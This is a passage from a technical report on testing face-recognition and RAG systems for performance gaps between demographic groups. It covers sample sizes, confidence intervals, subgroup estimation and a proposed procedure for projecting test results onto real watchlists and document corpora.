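The first term is the part of the gap due to missing passages. The other two are due to differences in how well the language model answers with and without the passages. Suppose P is 85.5% for the majority and 45% for the minority, a is 92% and 80%, and g is 10% for both. Accuracy is then 80.1% for the majority and 41.5% for the minority. Of the 38.6-point gap, 30.8 points come from missing passages and 7.8 from the language model using passages less well for the minority.

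Averaging avoids having to choose an order, but it is still a choice that affects the first term. That term would be 33.2 points with the majority's values of a and g, and 28.4 with the minority's. It also combines the corpus with the retriever, so separating them requires another factor.

Shapley values extend the averaging to any number of factors. They come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players by averaging what each player adds over every order in which the players could join. In the gallery example, the gallery adds 6.8 points if it changes first and 15.2 if it changes second, so its Shapley value is 11.0 points, or 39% of the gap. This share still depends on the scale used, and would be about 55% on a logarithmic scale, which turns the multiplied ratios into sums.

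In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) used Shapley values to divide a model's drop in performance in a new setting among the parts of the data that may have changed, such as patients' ages or the relationship between age and vital signs. In one test, they removed some older patients from intensive care data from the American Midwest to create a known difference, trained a model on the remaining data to predict deaths, and applied it in the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to age. Training a new model with more older patients then reduced the increase by 36.6%.

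The method requires the user to know which variables influence which. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which two causal explanations produce exactly the same loss of accuracy. The right attribution depends on which explanation is true, and the data alone cannot show that.

Later methods give more detail. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) divides a performance gap into three parts: changes in baseline characteristics, changes in other characteristics given the baseline ones, and changes in the outcome given both. It then looks for the variables responsible.

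In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another, where the small overall drop could hide a serious one for some patients. Their method, SHIFT, first tests whether any subgroup above a chosen size has lost more than a chosen amount of performance. If so, it tests whether a change in a few variables could explain the loss. SHIFT does not need a full causal diagram, but it treats an explanation as possible whenever the test fails to reject it, so a wrong explanation may survive when there is little data.

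Zhang's method and SHIFT both keep the model fixed and compare two sets of cases. If an evaluator treated an entire face search system as the model, its gallery would be fixed too, and neither method could attribute errors to it. The evaluator would have to include the gallery as a separate factor. An operator can often run the combinations that Zhang and colleagues have to estimate by reweighting data. Testing two versions each of the model, the gallery's mix and its photo quality takes only eight runs.

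## How many people must a test include before a subgroup's failure shows?

To show with 95% confidence that a system falsely matches fewer than 1 in 1,000 members of a group, an evaluator needs about 3,000 people from that group and no false matches among them. The National Physical Laboratory's tests of police algorithms had between 45 and 86 people in each of their six main groups. Tests with groups of that size can reveal a large failure, such as Cognitec's high false positive rate for Black women, but can easily miss a smaller one that still matters.

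### What "not statistically significant" means

A difference between two groups is statistically significant if chance would rarely produce one that large when the groups' true rates are equal. "Rarely" usually means less than 5% of the time, written p < 0.05. If a difference is not significant, the true rates may be equal, or the test may have included too few people to tell.

British officials have tried to reassure the public that their facial recognition systems show no statistically significant bias. The Home Office said this about its new algorithm, according to the news site DIGIT, and the Metropolitan Police made a similar statement about its live system at thresholds of 0.6 or higher. Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* reports that Pete Fussey, a British professor, objected that the 2023 test behind the police statement was too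 small to support it. At thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, the same test found significantly more false positives among Black people.

In its Cognitec test, the National Physical Laboratory counted a system as equitable if the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Under that rule, a system is more likely to pass if the test is smaller. At a threshold of 0.85, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 1.2% for Black women and 0.0% for White people, a difference the laboratory considered too small to be significant. But a rate of 1.2% means 12 false positives in every 1,000 searches for Black women who are not in the gallery. At a threshold of 0.80, where false positives were more common, the gap was much larger and clearly significant.

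Herlihy, Truong and colleagues were more careful with a similar result in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024). They checked 32 groups, defined by race, age and sex, for how often a model missed diabetes patients who would soon return to hospital. The differences between groups were not significant, but the estimates for most groups were very uncertain. The researchers concluded that the groups were too small, not that the model performed equally well for all of them.

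### The rule of three

Suppose a system would falsely match a share p of a group. The chance that n randomly chosen members include none of those people is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a test without errors:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Best practices in testing and reporting performance of biometric devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002), a National Physical Laboratory guide, gives the example of 300 independent trials without an error, which means the true error rate is 1% or less, with 95% confidence. A NIST (2015) reading list on the rule includes a 1983 medical article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything Allright?"

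If an algorithm had falsely matched none of the laboratory's 60 Black women, it could still falsely match about 5% of Black women in general. The table shows the chance that a test includes nobody the system would falsely match.

| True share falsely matched | Test of 60 people | Test of 300 | Test of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 1% | 55% | 5% | Almost 0% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 74% | 5% |

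Recruiting 3,000 people for each of six groups would take 18,000 volunteers, and the National Physical Laboratory had 401. A larger watchlist can reduce the number needed. If the false positive identification rate is proportional to the size of the watchlist, as the laboratory assumed for Corsight, a rate below 1% with 180,000 photographs implies a rate below 0.1% with 18,000. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 people per group.

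Ordinary deployments involve far more people than any volunteer test. If a group made up 5% of the 500,000 faces in the rail trial that Liang describes and had no false matches, the rule of three would put its false match rate below about 1 in 8,000. But to calculate this, the operator would need to know who had walked past, and commuters who pass the same camera every day add less information than new people. The trial also had only one false match, which is too few to show whether one group has more than its share.

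### Why repeated searches count for less

The rule of three requires independent trials. The 60 Black women in the Corsight test walked past the cameras about 600 times, but if a woman looks like someone on the watchlist during one walk, she will probably look like that person during the next. Mansfield and Wayman warn that ten samples from each of 100 people do not give the same certainty as one sample from each of 1,000.

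A standard formula gives the number of independent trials that would be equally informative. For n people with m trials each, it is

effective number = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two trials of the same person. For 60 women with ten walks each, the effective number is 600 if ρ is 0, about 109 if it is 0.5, and 60 if it is 1. With no false alerts, the upper bound on the error rate would therefore be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%.

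Corsight's seven false alerts at a threshold of 55 came from only three people. One of them, a Black woman, triggered five false alerts in ten walks, a rate of 50%. The other 59 Black women triggered none, so the group's average FPIR was 50%/60, or 0.83%. The standard error, which estimates how much this average would vary between samples of volunteers, was also 0.83%. The two are equal whenever one person accounts for the whole rate. If another woman had volunteered in place of the one who triggered the alerts, the group's rate might well have been zero.

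Treating the 600 walks as independent would cut the standard error to 0.37% and make the estimate look much more reliable than it is. The National Physical Laboratory avoided this mistake by calculating a rate for each person and averaging those rates.

The number of people affected also helps explain why the laboratory found a significant difference at a threshold of 50 but not at 55. White people made up 168 of the 401 volunteers, and none of them had a false alert at either threshold. At 55, only three people had false alerts. If everyone faced the same risk, the chance that none of the three was White would be about 20%. At 50, ten people had false alerts, and the chance that none of them was White would be about 0.4%.

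Cognitec's 1.2% false positive rate for Black women at a threshold of 0.85 is hard to interpret for the same reason. It could mean that seven of the 60 women each had one false positive in about ten searches, or that one woman had all seven. False positives for seven women would be good evidence of a problem for the group, but one woman might have a close lookalike in the gallery. The laboratory does not say how many women had false positives.

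Under another rule in Mansfield and Wayman, a test needs at least 30 errors to give 90% confidence that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. Corsight's algorithm produced 48 false alerts at a threshold of 45, but they involved only 27 people. Even the rate for all groups together is therefore less certain than it would be if each alert had involved a different person.

Researchers who ignore repeated use of the same people in a test can also find a difference that does not exist. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, simulated two equally accurate face-matching algorithms using five photographs of each of 50 people. Several common methods produced error bars so narrow that one algorithm appeared worse.

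Herlihy and colleagues found a similar problem in a comparison of speech recognition systems. The data contained 4,282 recordings but only 105 speakers. When the researchers treated the recordings as independent, they found that particular combinations of race and sex had a significant effect beyond the separate effects of each. When they averaged the results for each speaker, the separate effects remained, but the evidence for an added effect of the combinations disappeared.

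In a test of a RAG system, questions answered by the same document form a cluster. If an evaluator writes ten questions from each of 30 documents, for 300 in total, one document that the retriever cannot find may cause ten failures. The test is then weaker evidence of how the system handles a group's other questions than its size suggests.

### Error bars for small tests

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that are compatible with a result. The usual formula for a measured rate r from n independent trials is

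r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n)

If there are no errors, this interval has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty. The same problem affects the laboratory's figures for White volunteers at Corsight's threshold of 55, which were an FPIR of 0.00% with a standard error of 0.00%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated language model tests with 3 to 100 questions to see how often such intervals contained the true accuracy. With 100 independent questions, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. When several questions concerned the same passage, the intervals in small tests still contained it too rarely, even with a standard correction for clustering.

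For independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100% and never has zero width. If none of 60 people has a false match, the Wilson interval for the share of people affected runs from 0% to 6.0%. If one does, it runs from 0.3% to 8.9%. For clustered questions, they recommend a Bayesian model that includes the clusters.

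An evaluator can estimate the necessary size of a test in advance. To have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between two groups with true accuracies p₁ and p₂, the number of independent questions needed from each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For accuracies of 90% and 80%, this gives about 200 questions per group. Halving the gap, to 90% and 85%, more than triples the number to about 680.

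Comparing two models usually takes fewer questions when both answer the same ones, because difficult questions tend to affect both. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) estimates that the smallest difference between models that a random sample from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions, can detect is about 6.6 points with 50 questions and 4.4 points with 100. Different groups of users often ask different questions, so a comparison between groups may not have this advantage.

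### False alarms from testing many groups

Testing more groups makes an evaluator more likely to find a real failure, but also more likely to find a false one by chance. If there are no real differences, each test still has a 5% chance of a significant result. With k independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 46% for 12 tests.

The National Physical Laboratory reports 12 main tests for Cognitec's algorithm, six for false positives and six for finding the right person. It acknowledges that some results could appear significant by chance but says a correction was not needed. The simplest one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% limit by the number of tests, so a result would need a p-value below 0.0042. The difference in FPIR between women and men (p = 0.025) would no longer be significant, and the overall test for age (p = 0.005) would narrowly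 miss the limit. The differences by ethnicity and between Black women and Black men (p < 0.001) would remain significant, so the main finding does not depend on whether the correction is applied.

The correction for multiple tests makes real differences harder to detect. With 12 tests, an evaluator would need about 340 questions per group instead of 200 to have the same chance of detecting a gap between 90% and 80% accuracy. If the evaluator cannot add questions, the correction may hide the kind of failure they were looking for.

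Whether a false alarm or a missed failure is worse depends on how the result will be used. If a significant result only leads to another test with new people, a false alarm wastes some time and money, while a missed failure may continue for years. A looser significance threshold then makes sense for the first test, as long as evaluators report how many comparisons they made and treat the results as provisional. Withdrawing a system without a second test requires stronger evidence.

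### Testing whether groups are treated equally

In an ordinary significance test, the evaluator assumes that the groups do not differ and checks whether the data contradict this, whereas in an equivalence test the starting assumption is that the difference is too large to accept. The evaluator chooses a margin, such as three percentage points, and concludes that the groups are equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that margin. A small test produces a wide interval and so usually fails to show equivalence.

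The table shows how the two tests can give conflicting results when the margin is three points. It uses 95% intervals for both, although equivalence tests usually use slightly narrower 90% intervals.

| Interval for the gap | Significant difference? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 2 points | No | Yes |
| −3 to 9 points | No | Not shown |
| 0.5 to 2 points | Yes | Yes |
| 4 to 9 points | Yes | No |

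The difference is not significant in the first two rows, but only the first result is evidence of equal treatment. In the third row, the difference is real but too small to matter by the chosen standard.

The National Physical Laboratory says equitability requires outcomes to be "broadly equivalent", but for Corsight it checked the College of Policing's limit of 1 in 1,000 only when the differences in outcomes were significant. Under an equivalence approach, it would always check the limit, and would compare it with the upper end of the interval around the measured rate instead of the rate itself.

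At a threshold of 55, the upper end for Black women is about 2.2% by the usual formula (0.83% plus 1.645 standard errors). That scales to 0.22% with a watchlist of 18,000, over twice the limit, and to 0.022% with a watchlist of 1,800, well below it. The usual formula is unreliable when only one woman has false alerts, but a much more cautious calculation leads to the same conclusion. If 8.9% of Black women had a lookalike and the system flagged them on every walk, the rate would be 0.89% with the larger watchlist and 0.089% with the smaller. The test therefore supports the laboratory's verdict for the smaller watchlist, provided the scaling is right and the watchlist is evenly split, but it does not show that the system meets the limit with the larger one.

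Equivalence tests need many people, particularly when the margin, the largest gap considered acceptable, is small. If a RAG system is 90% accurate for each of two groups, an evaluator needs about 620 independent questions from each group to have an 80% chance of showing that the gap is under five percentage points. For a margin of two points, the number is about 3,900. Someone must choose the margin, preferably before seeing the results.

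### Estimates that borrow from other data

When an evaluator cannot recruit more people, other results may help, such as those for the same group at a lower threshold, where errors are more common. Corsight's FPIR for Black women fell from 10.24% at a threshold of 40 to 2.67% at 50, roughly halving with every five points. At that rate, it would be about 1.4% at 55. The laboratory's overall estimate, that FPIR halves with every 3.5 points, gives about 1.0%. With a watchlist of 18,000, the rate would be 0.10% to 0.14%, at or slightly above the limit. This method assumes that the pattern continues, but it uses many more false alerts than the five recorded at 55.

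Statistical models can also borrow from other groups. The simplest kind moves each group's result towards the overall average:

estimate = average + w × (group's result − average), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ² is the variance of the groups' true rates, and σ² is the variance expressing the uncertainty in the group's own result. Suppose a system's average accuracy is 90%, groups typically differ from it by about five points, and one group scores 70% on 25 questions. Then w is 0.41 and the group's estimated accuracy is about 82%. With 250 questions, w rises to 0.87 and the estimate falls to about 73%.

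Such estimates are more accurate on average because very low scores in tiny samples are often partly bad luck. But if the group's accuracy really is 70%, the estimate of 82% hides more than half of the problem.

Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, estimate a model's performance for one group partly from its results for similar groups. For example, to estimate a medical model's performance for African American men aged 39 to 52, their method also uses results for younger African American men and for White men of the same age. It fits a second model that predicts the medical model's scores from each patient's group, other characteristics and true outcome, and then calculates error rates from those predictions.

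Miller and colleagues tested the method on simulated heart disease risks and on real hospital records, taking small samples from large datasets so that they could check the estimates. The method improved estimates most for the smallest groups. But when the second model was too simple to capture how race, age and sex combined, its estimates could be worse than the ordinary ones. A check on data held back from the fitting revealed these cases, and they advise using the ordinary estimates when a model fails it. The method also slightly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. Because the groups share data, their estimates are correlated, which makes the gap between two groups harder to measure.

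The method of Herlihy and colleagues predicts each group's error rate directly, so it also works for systems that do not produce a risk score. A regression estimates the effects of race, age, sex and other factors, with a separate term for each combination. A penalty keeps these effects small unless the data support them. As the penalty increases from zero, the estimates move from each group's observed error rate toward a single rate for all groups.

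Herlihy and colleagues tested a method for estimating results by subgroup on samples of 5,000 hospital records. One sample had 2,689 women, but only six were Hispanic and over 80. For groups of 25 or fewer, the method was much more accurate than calculating each result separately, and its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower while remaining reliable. Two older methods that simply move results towards the average did about as well. The researchers tested their method only on hospital and speech data, and in the speech data it made the best and worst groups look more alike.

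The Cognitec results show how borrowing information from other subgroups could go wrong in a face search. At a threshold of 0.80, FPIR was 0.4% for Black men, 0.1% for White women and 0.0% for White men. A model that added the effects of race and sex would predict about 0.5% for Black women, but the measured rate was 9.9%. The separate term in Herlihy and colleagues' method might capture most of this difference if the test included 60 Black women, but with only six, the method's penalty could remove much of it from the estimate.

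A model could also include each group's share of the gallery or how well the corpus covers that group's questions, which would help it predict failures that come from the reference data. Neither study tested this.

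## How should a system be tested so that these failures show?

A test can reveal these failures if it measures how often the system fails for each group of users against each part of the reference data, then adjusts the results to match the collection the operator uses. The closest published example is a test of NEC's NeoFace algorithm at the National Physical Laboratory. In *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, Mansfield (2023) measured false matches on an evenly split gallery and used them to estimate the rates for typical London and South Wales watchlists. Although the algorithm and volunteers were the same, the highest estimate at the lowest threshold tested was for Black women with the London watchlist and for White men with the South Wales one.

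### Six steps

Evaluators have already tried most of the steps below, but separately. The sequence as a whole is a proposal.

| Step | What the evaluator does | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record provenance | Notes each reference item's source, date, quality and reason for inclusion | Partly. The laboratory had the sex, ethnicity and age for its test photographs, but Essex Police does not routinely count its watchlists by group |
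| 2. Define strata | Divides both the users and the reference data into groups | Yes. The laboratory used the same six groups for its volunteers and its gallery |
| 3. Test each pairing | Runs searches or questions from each user group against each part of the collection, some with an answer there and some without | Yes for faces. For RAG, separate studies have covered pairs of languages and unanswerable questions |
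| 4. Project | Adjusts the results to the collection in use | Mansfield did this for two typical watchlists, but not for a real one |
| 5. Report the worst stratum | Gives its error rate, the uncertainty, the threshold and the version of the software and data | Mostly. The National Physical Laboratory did so for Corsight's algorithm, but not for a real watchlist |
| 6. Test again | Repeats the affected steps when the collection or the software changes | Proposed here as a routine. Mansfield suggests checking a specific watchlist before a deployment |

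### Recording what is in the collection

For a face gallery, the record should include when police took each photograph, its quality, why the person is on the list, when the photograph is due for deletion, and which photographs show the same person. Photograph quality affects false matches as well as missed ones. Mansfield notes that poor watchlist photographs tended to increase false alerts in earlier deployments. NeoFace rejected about 2,000 of the 180,000 custody photographs in the test, including some taken from the side, and the testers did not change its settings to accept them. A force that put such photographs on its watchlist could have more false alerts than it would expect from the test.

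In a document collection, each document's record should include its language, its date, the country or population it applies to, and whether a newer version has replaced it. Without the country, an evaluator cannot count how often the system gives a Scottish tenant an English rule.

Police already hold much of this information. The laboratory could build a gallery with 30,000 photographs from each group because custody records include self-reported ethnicity. A force that draws its watchlist from the same records could count the people on it by ethnicity in the same way. Essex Police says it collects such figures only for a "specific deep-dive analysis", so it can evidently produce them.

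### Including searches that have no right answer

In about 4,000 searches for people in the gallery, NeoFace ranked the right person first every time. Mansfield therefore calls searches of stored photographs equitable. This result is the basis for the police statement in *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* that performance did not vary between groups. But these searches could not reveal a difference in false positives between groups, because the right person was always in the gallery.

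In the same study, the volunteers' scores against strangers did vary. Of the 17 volunteers who scored 0.56 or more against at least one stranger, 11 were Black, although Black volunteers accounted for only 26% of the searches. Excluding a pair of identical twins, the highest score between strangers was 0.653. Thirteen true matches scored lower, so even with perfect ranking, no threshold would have found everyone without also returning a stranger.

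An evaluator also has to make sure that the people in the non-mated searches are absent from the gallery, because otherwise correct matches would count as false positives. Some volunteers might have had a custody photograph in the gallery, so the testers checked six suspiciously high scores and removed four people.

A RAG test needs questions whose answers are missing from the corpus, because only these questions show whether the model guesses. It also needs questions from users. An operator who wrote every question from the documents, as Amiraz and colleagues did for their study of retrieval, would never discover what the corpus lacks.

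### Projecting the results to the watchlist in use

The projection uses selectivity, the average number of wrong candidates per non-mated search, which ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 1* includes among its metrics for identification. Mansfield's method splits it by the group of the candidate. For probes from one group, let s₁ be the average number of wrong candidates from the first part of the test gallery, m₁ the number of photographs in that part, and n₁ the number of such photographs in the real watchlist. Then:

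expected wrong candidates = s₁ × n₁/m₁ + s₂ × n₂/m₂ + … + s_k × n_k/m_k

The evaluator repeats the calculation for each group of probes. The sum is an estimate of selectivity. At high thresholds it is also close to the false positive identification rate (FPIR), because a search seldom returns more than one wrong candidate.

Suppose a test gallery of 180,000 photographs includes 30,000 from the probe's own group. A non-mated search returns an average of 0.09 wrong candidates from that group and 0.01 from the other 150,000 photographs. The operator's watchlist has 10,000 photographs. Scaling by size alone gives 0.10 × 10,000/180,000, or 0.56%, whoever is on the list. The projection gives different answers for different lists:

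| Photographs of the probe's group on the watchlist | Wrong candidates from that group | Wrong candidates from other groups | Expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.09% | 0.06% | 0.15% |
| 1,667 | 0.50% | 0.06% | 0.56% |
| 5,000 | 1.50% | 0.03% | 1.5% |

The rate estimated from watchlist size alone is correct only in the middle row, where the group makes up a sixth of the watchlist, as it did in the test. The estimate is too high by a factor of 3.6 for the first list and too low by a factor of 2.8 for the last.

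### The London and South Wales estimates

Mansfield applied the method to two hypothetical watchlists, one of 10,000 photographs for London's Metropolitan Police and one of 1,000 for South Wales Police. Each had the same demographic mix as the people its force had arrested in 2020/21. The table shows the estimated FPIR at NeoFace's default threshold of 0.60 and at 0.56, the lowest threshold tested.

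| Person in the probe | London, 0.60 | London, 0.56 | South Wales, 0.60 | South Wales, 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian woman | Below 1 in 10,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 | Below 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 86,000 |
| Asian man | 1 in 4,600 | 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 67,000 |
| Black woman | 1 in 4,700 | 1 in 920 | Below 1 in 100,000 | Below 1 in 100,000 |
| Black man | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 84,000 |
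| White woman | Below 1 in 10,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 | Below 1 in 100,000 | Below 1 in 100,000 |
| White man | Below 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,800 | Below 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32,000 |

The South Wales watchlist is a tenth the size of London's. At a threshold of 0.56, scaling the London estimates by size alone would give a rate of about 1 in 9,200 for Black women in South Wales. The projected rate is about 1 in 125,000, roughly 14 times lower, presumably because Black women make up a much smaller share of arrests there. For White men, scaling by size alone would give 1 in 58,000, and the projected rate is nearly twice that.

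The estimate for White men, however, depends on one man. Only two White volunteers scored 0.56 or more against a stranger in these searches, and one must have been a woman, because the unrounded estimate for White women is above zero. The lower estimate for Black women has a firmer basis, since 11 Black volunteers scored that high.

Mansfield considers the remaining differences in South Wales unlikely to matter unless somewhat more than 32,000 people pass the cameras in a deployment. Mansfield warns that the difference in London at 0.56 could have a noticeable effect, depending on who is in the crowd and how many people pass.

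### Scaling by size alone

In its 2026 report on Corsight's algorithm, the National Physical Laboratory scaled its results by watchlist size alone, although it acknowledges that a watchlist's make-up can affect differences between groups.

The watchlist's demographic mix matters more when a result is close to the limit of 1 in 1,000 (0.1%). With 18,000 photographs and a threshold of 55, the estimated FPIR for Black women is 0.083%. If all their false matches were with other Black women, the rate would reach the limit once Black women made up 20% of the watchlist, up from 17% in the test. With 1,800 photographs and a threshold of 50, the estimate is 0.027%, and under the same assumption Black women would have to make up more than 60% of the list. The smaller watchlist would therefore stay within the limit for almost any realistic mix, but a small change in the mix could push the larger one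 over it.

The laboratory may have had enough data for a fuller projection, because it logged the highest-scoring watchlist photograph for each person who triggered an alert. The log omits any other candidates above the threshold, but there would be few of them at high thresholds.

### What the projection assumes

The projection assumes that each part of the real watchlist differs from the same part of the test gallery only in size. If the real photographs are worse, or show people of different ages, the estimate could be wrong even when the counts are right. Mansfield also used the results for still photographs to estimate rates for live video, since mostly the same groups of volunteers had high scores in both.

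A bigger concern is that false matches may not vary with the size of the gallery. In NIST's 2019 tests, some algorithms, including NEC's, had almost the same false positive identification rate (FPIR) whatever the gallery size. The version of NeoFace that police use may work differently, but if it does not, reducing the watchlist from 178,000 photographs to 10,000 would leave the measured live rate near 0.30% rather than lower it to the 0.017% that Mansfield estimates. The evaluator can check this by repeating the searches on a random tenth of the test gallery. If the false positives do not fall to about a tenth, the projection is not valid for that algorithm.

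An evaluator can avoid these assumptions by searching for the volunteers in the real watchlist, as Mansfield suggests doing before a deployment. But a short watchlist produces hardly any false matches. At a rate of 1 in 32,000, the study's 3,943 non-mated searches would produce 0.12 false matches on average, so finding none would reveal very little. The two methods work better together, because the large test gallery provides error rates for each group and the direct check can catch an individual on the list who resembles many people.

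### Reporting the worst stratum

For each threshold and watchlist size, the Corsight report gives the FPIR and standard error for the group with the highest rate. With 1,800 photographs and a threshold of 40, for example, the estimate for Black women is 0.103% with a standard error of 0.023%. The estimate exceeds the limit, but the standard error shows that the true rate could be on either side of it.

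Results for small groups vary by chance, so the worst result among many groups is likely to be worse than that group's true rate. The test report should therefore give the result for every group and the number of people in each.

A usable test report gives the algorithm version, the detection settings, the threshold, and the date and make-up of the watchlist. Detection settings can change the results even when the threshold stays the same. In the NeoFace test, at a threshold of 0.60, relaxing the rules for which faces the software would process raised the true positive identification rate (TPIR) from 85% to 89% and the false positive identification rate (FPIR) from 0.25% to 0.30%.

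Readers can also attribute a result to the wrong product. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* points out that one figure quoted in connection with Essex Police came from the test of NeoFace, although the force uses Corsight's software.

### A report table for a RAG system

Suppose a housing charity tests its chatbot with questions from tenants in England and Scotland. For each question, an adviser checks whether the corpus contains the answer and, if so, in which kind of document. The figures in this example are invented.

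| Tenants | Source of the answer | Share of questions | Right passage found | Accuracy given the right passage | No answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | Charity's guides | 70% | 92% | 94% | 6% |
| England | Government pages | 25% | 84% | 90% | 10% |
| England | Not in the corpus | 5% | – | – | 60% |
| Scotland | Charity's guides | 20% | 70% | 92% | 12% |
| Scotland | Government pages | 40% | 75% | 90% | 15% |
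| Scotland | Not in the corpus | 40% | – | – | 35% |

Coverage is 95% for tenants in England and 60% for tenants in Scotland. If the system never answers correctly without the right passage, multiplying across each row and adding the results gives an accuracy of 79% for England and 40% for Scotland.

A single abstention rate would mix correct refusals, where the corpus lacks the answer, with mistaken ones, where the corpus contains it. In this example, the chatbot answers 65% of the Scottish questions that the corpus does not cover, or 26% of all Scottish questions. The equivalent share for England is 2%. The charity should first add Scottish documents, and until then it should stop the chatbot from guessing.

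Each row also needs enough questions to be reliable. Detecting a difference between 90% and 80% accuracy takes about 200 questions per group, but only 5% of the questions from England have no answer in the corpus. The charity would have to collect about 4,000 ordinary questions from England to get 200 of these. It would do better to seek out extra questions for the rare rows, then weight each row by its share in the table when calculating the overall figures.

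There is no simple formula for predicting RAG results on another corpus, because adding documents can push the right passage down the ranking. But the operator has the whole corpus and can test the system on it directly. The report should give the date of that corpus, the versions of the embedding model and the language model, and the number of passages the language model receives.

### When to test again

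If only the mix of people on a watchlist changes, the operator can update the projection with the new counts without running more searches. It can also calculate in advance when a change would matter. In the invented case with a watchlist of 10,000, the expected rate reaches 1 in 1,000 when about 114 photographs show people from the probe's group, so the operator could set an alert for that number.

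New software, new detection settings or a new source of photographs requires new searches, because any of these can change the error rates themselves.

For a corpus that changes daily, the operator could keep a fixed set of questions for each row of the table and rerun the search step after each large update. Software can check the results with little human effort, because the evaluator has already recorded which passages contain the answers. The operator would still need to collect new questions occasionally, since users may start asking about topics the old set does not cover.

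### Existing standards and rules

The main international standard on group differences in biometric systems is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 10* (2024). It requires a written plan before the test begins. The plan must name the groups, the error measures, the size of difference that matters and the number of people needed, and give reasons for these choices. The standard leaves regulators and buyers to decide how large a difference is acceptable, and it gives no guidance on finding the cause of a difference.

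Testers must also report any difference between the test and the conditions in which the system will operate. On a plain reading, this includes a test gallery with a different mix of people from the working one. The standard therefore supports disclosing the gallery's make-up, and the procedure here goes further by using it to adjust the results. A revision of the standard began in January 2025, according to *Information technology*, a project listing from the German standards body DIN.

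*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives broader advice on testing a system separately for different groups, organised around 11 questions such as who runs the test, which groups it covers and how the evaluator obtains the data. None of the questions is about the collection that a system searches, although face identification is one of the paper's main examples.

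Some of their advice still applies directly. They explain that testing a whole system makes it easier to find gaps that will harm people in use, while testing its parts makes it easier to find the causes. But a test of one part can miss a failure in another. If face-detection software misses some people, a test that uses only detected faces cannot show it. They also distinguish exploratory tests, which look for possible problems, from confirmatory tests, which check a stated hypothesis under careful controls. They consider most well-known studies of group differences exploratory.

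In November 2026, the British Home Office announced that police technologies must undergo rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog will be able to seek a court injunction against a force that does not comply, and the government will develop a code of practice with the watchdog. The announcement does not mention the make-up of galleries. It calls the new algorithm for searching stored photographs "without bias", but the laboratory's error-free results for Idemia came from good photographs, an evenly split gallery and a particular range of thresholds. The code could require forces to check that these results hold for their own photographs and galleries.

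For RAG systems, the British government's official record could have separate fields for training data and reference data. That would make it harder to overlook the corpus, which may have happened with GOV.UK Chat. The report table above could supply the information for the reference data field.

### Group labels are sensitive and crude

Barocas and colleagues warn that data on people's race or gender can itself do harm, and that some people may not want their group evaluated. Labels guessed from photographs may also be wrong, and they impose an identity on people who have not been asked. ISO/IEC also advises against guessing labels this way, because a lens that distorts the width of a face could affect both the label and the match score, creating a false link between group and accuracy.

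The procedure needs fewer labels than it may seem to. The projection uses only the number of photographs from each group, so a police force could count them from existing custody records and keep only the totals. Testers can search for labelled volunteers in the real watchlist without labelling the people on it. In a RAG test, the evaluator can recruit people from each group to ask questions, and does not have to record who the chatbot's ordinary users are.

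Crude labels are harder to overcome. In the NeoFace study, "Asian" included people of Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and Chinese descent. If the algorithm mainly confuses Chinese people with one another, the projection will be wrong for a watchlist whose proportion of Chinese people differs from the test gallery's. The study also left people of mixed or other ethnicity out of its gallery so that the main groups would be larger. It had only 24 volunteers from those backgrounds, too few to show much about how the system treats them.

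Evaluators can use traits such as skin tone, hairstyle or glasses instead. Barocas and colleagues note that this avoids some difficulties but makes it harder to draw conclusions about race or gender, which often affect who is disadvantaged. Evaluators can reasonably start with the self-reported groups, then examine individual failures for patterns that the group labels don't show.

### The number of combinations grows quickly

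Six groups of probes and six parts of a gallery make 36 combinations. Dividing each probe group and each gallery part into four age bands would make 576. In the NeoFace study, only 17 volunteers scored 0.56 or more against a stranger, so there is little data even for 36 combinations.

An evaluator can merge the combinations that matter least. The invented face example divides the gallery into just two parts, the probe's own group and everyone else. With six groups, this gives 12 rates instead of 36. Merging loses information if a group is often confused with one particular other group, but the evaluator can check for such confusion at a lower threshold, where false matches are more common.

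For a face gallery, the important divisions are between groups in which strangers resemble each other and which the real gallery represents unevenly. For a corpus, they are between groups of users who need different answers or write in different ways. Barocas and colleagues suggest using exploratory tests to identify combinations for a later confirmatory test, which uses a limited budget better than testing every combination thinly.

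### A balanced test and a realistic test answer different questions

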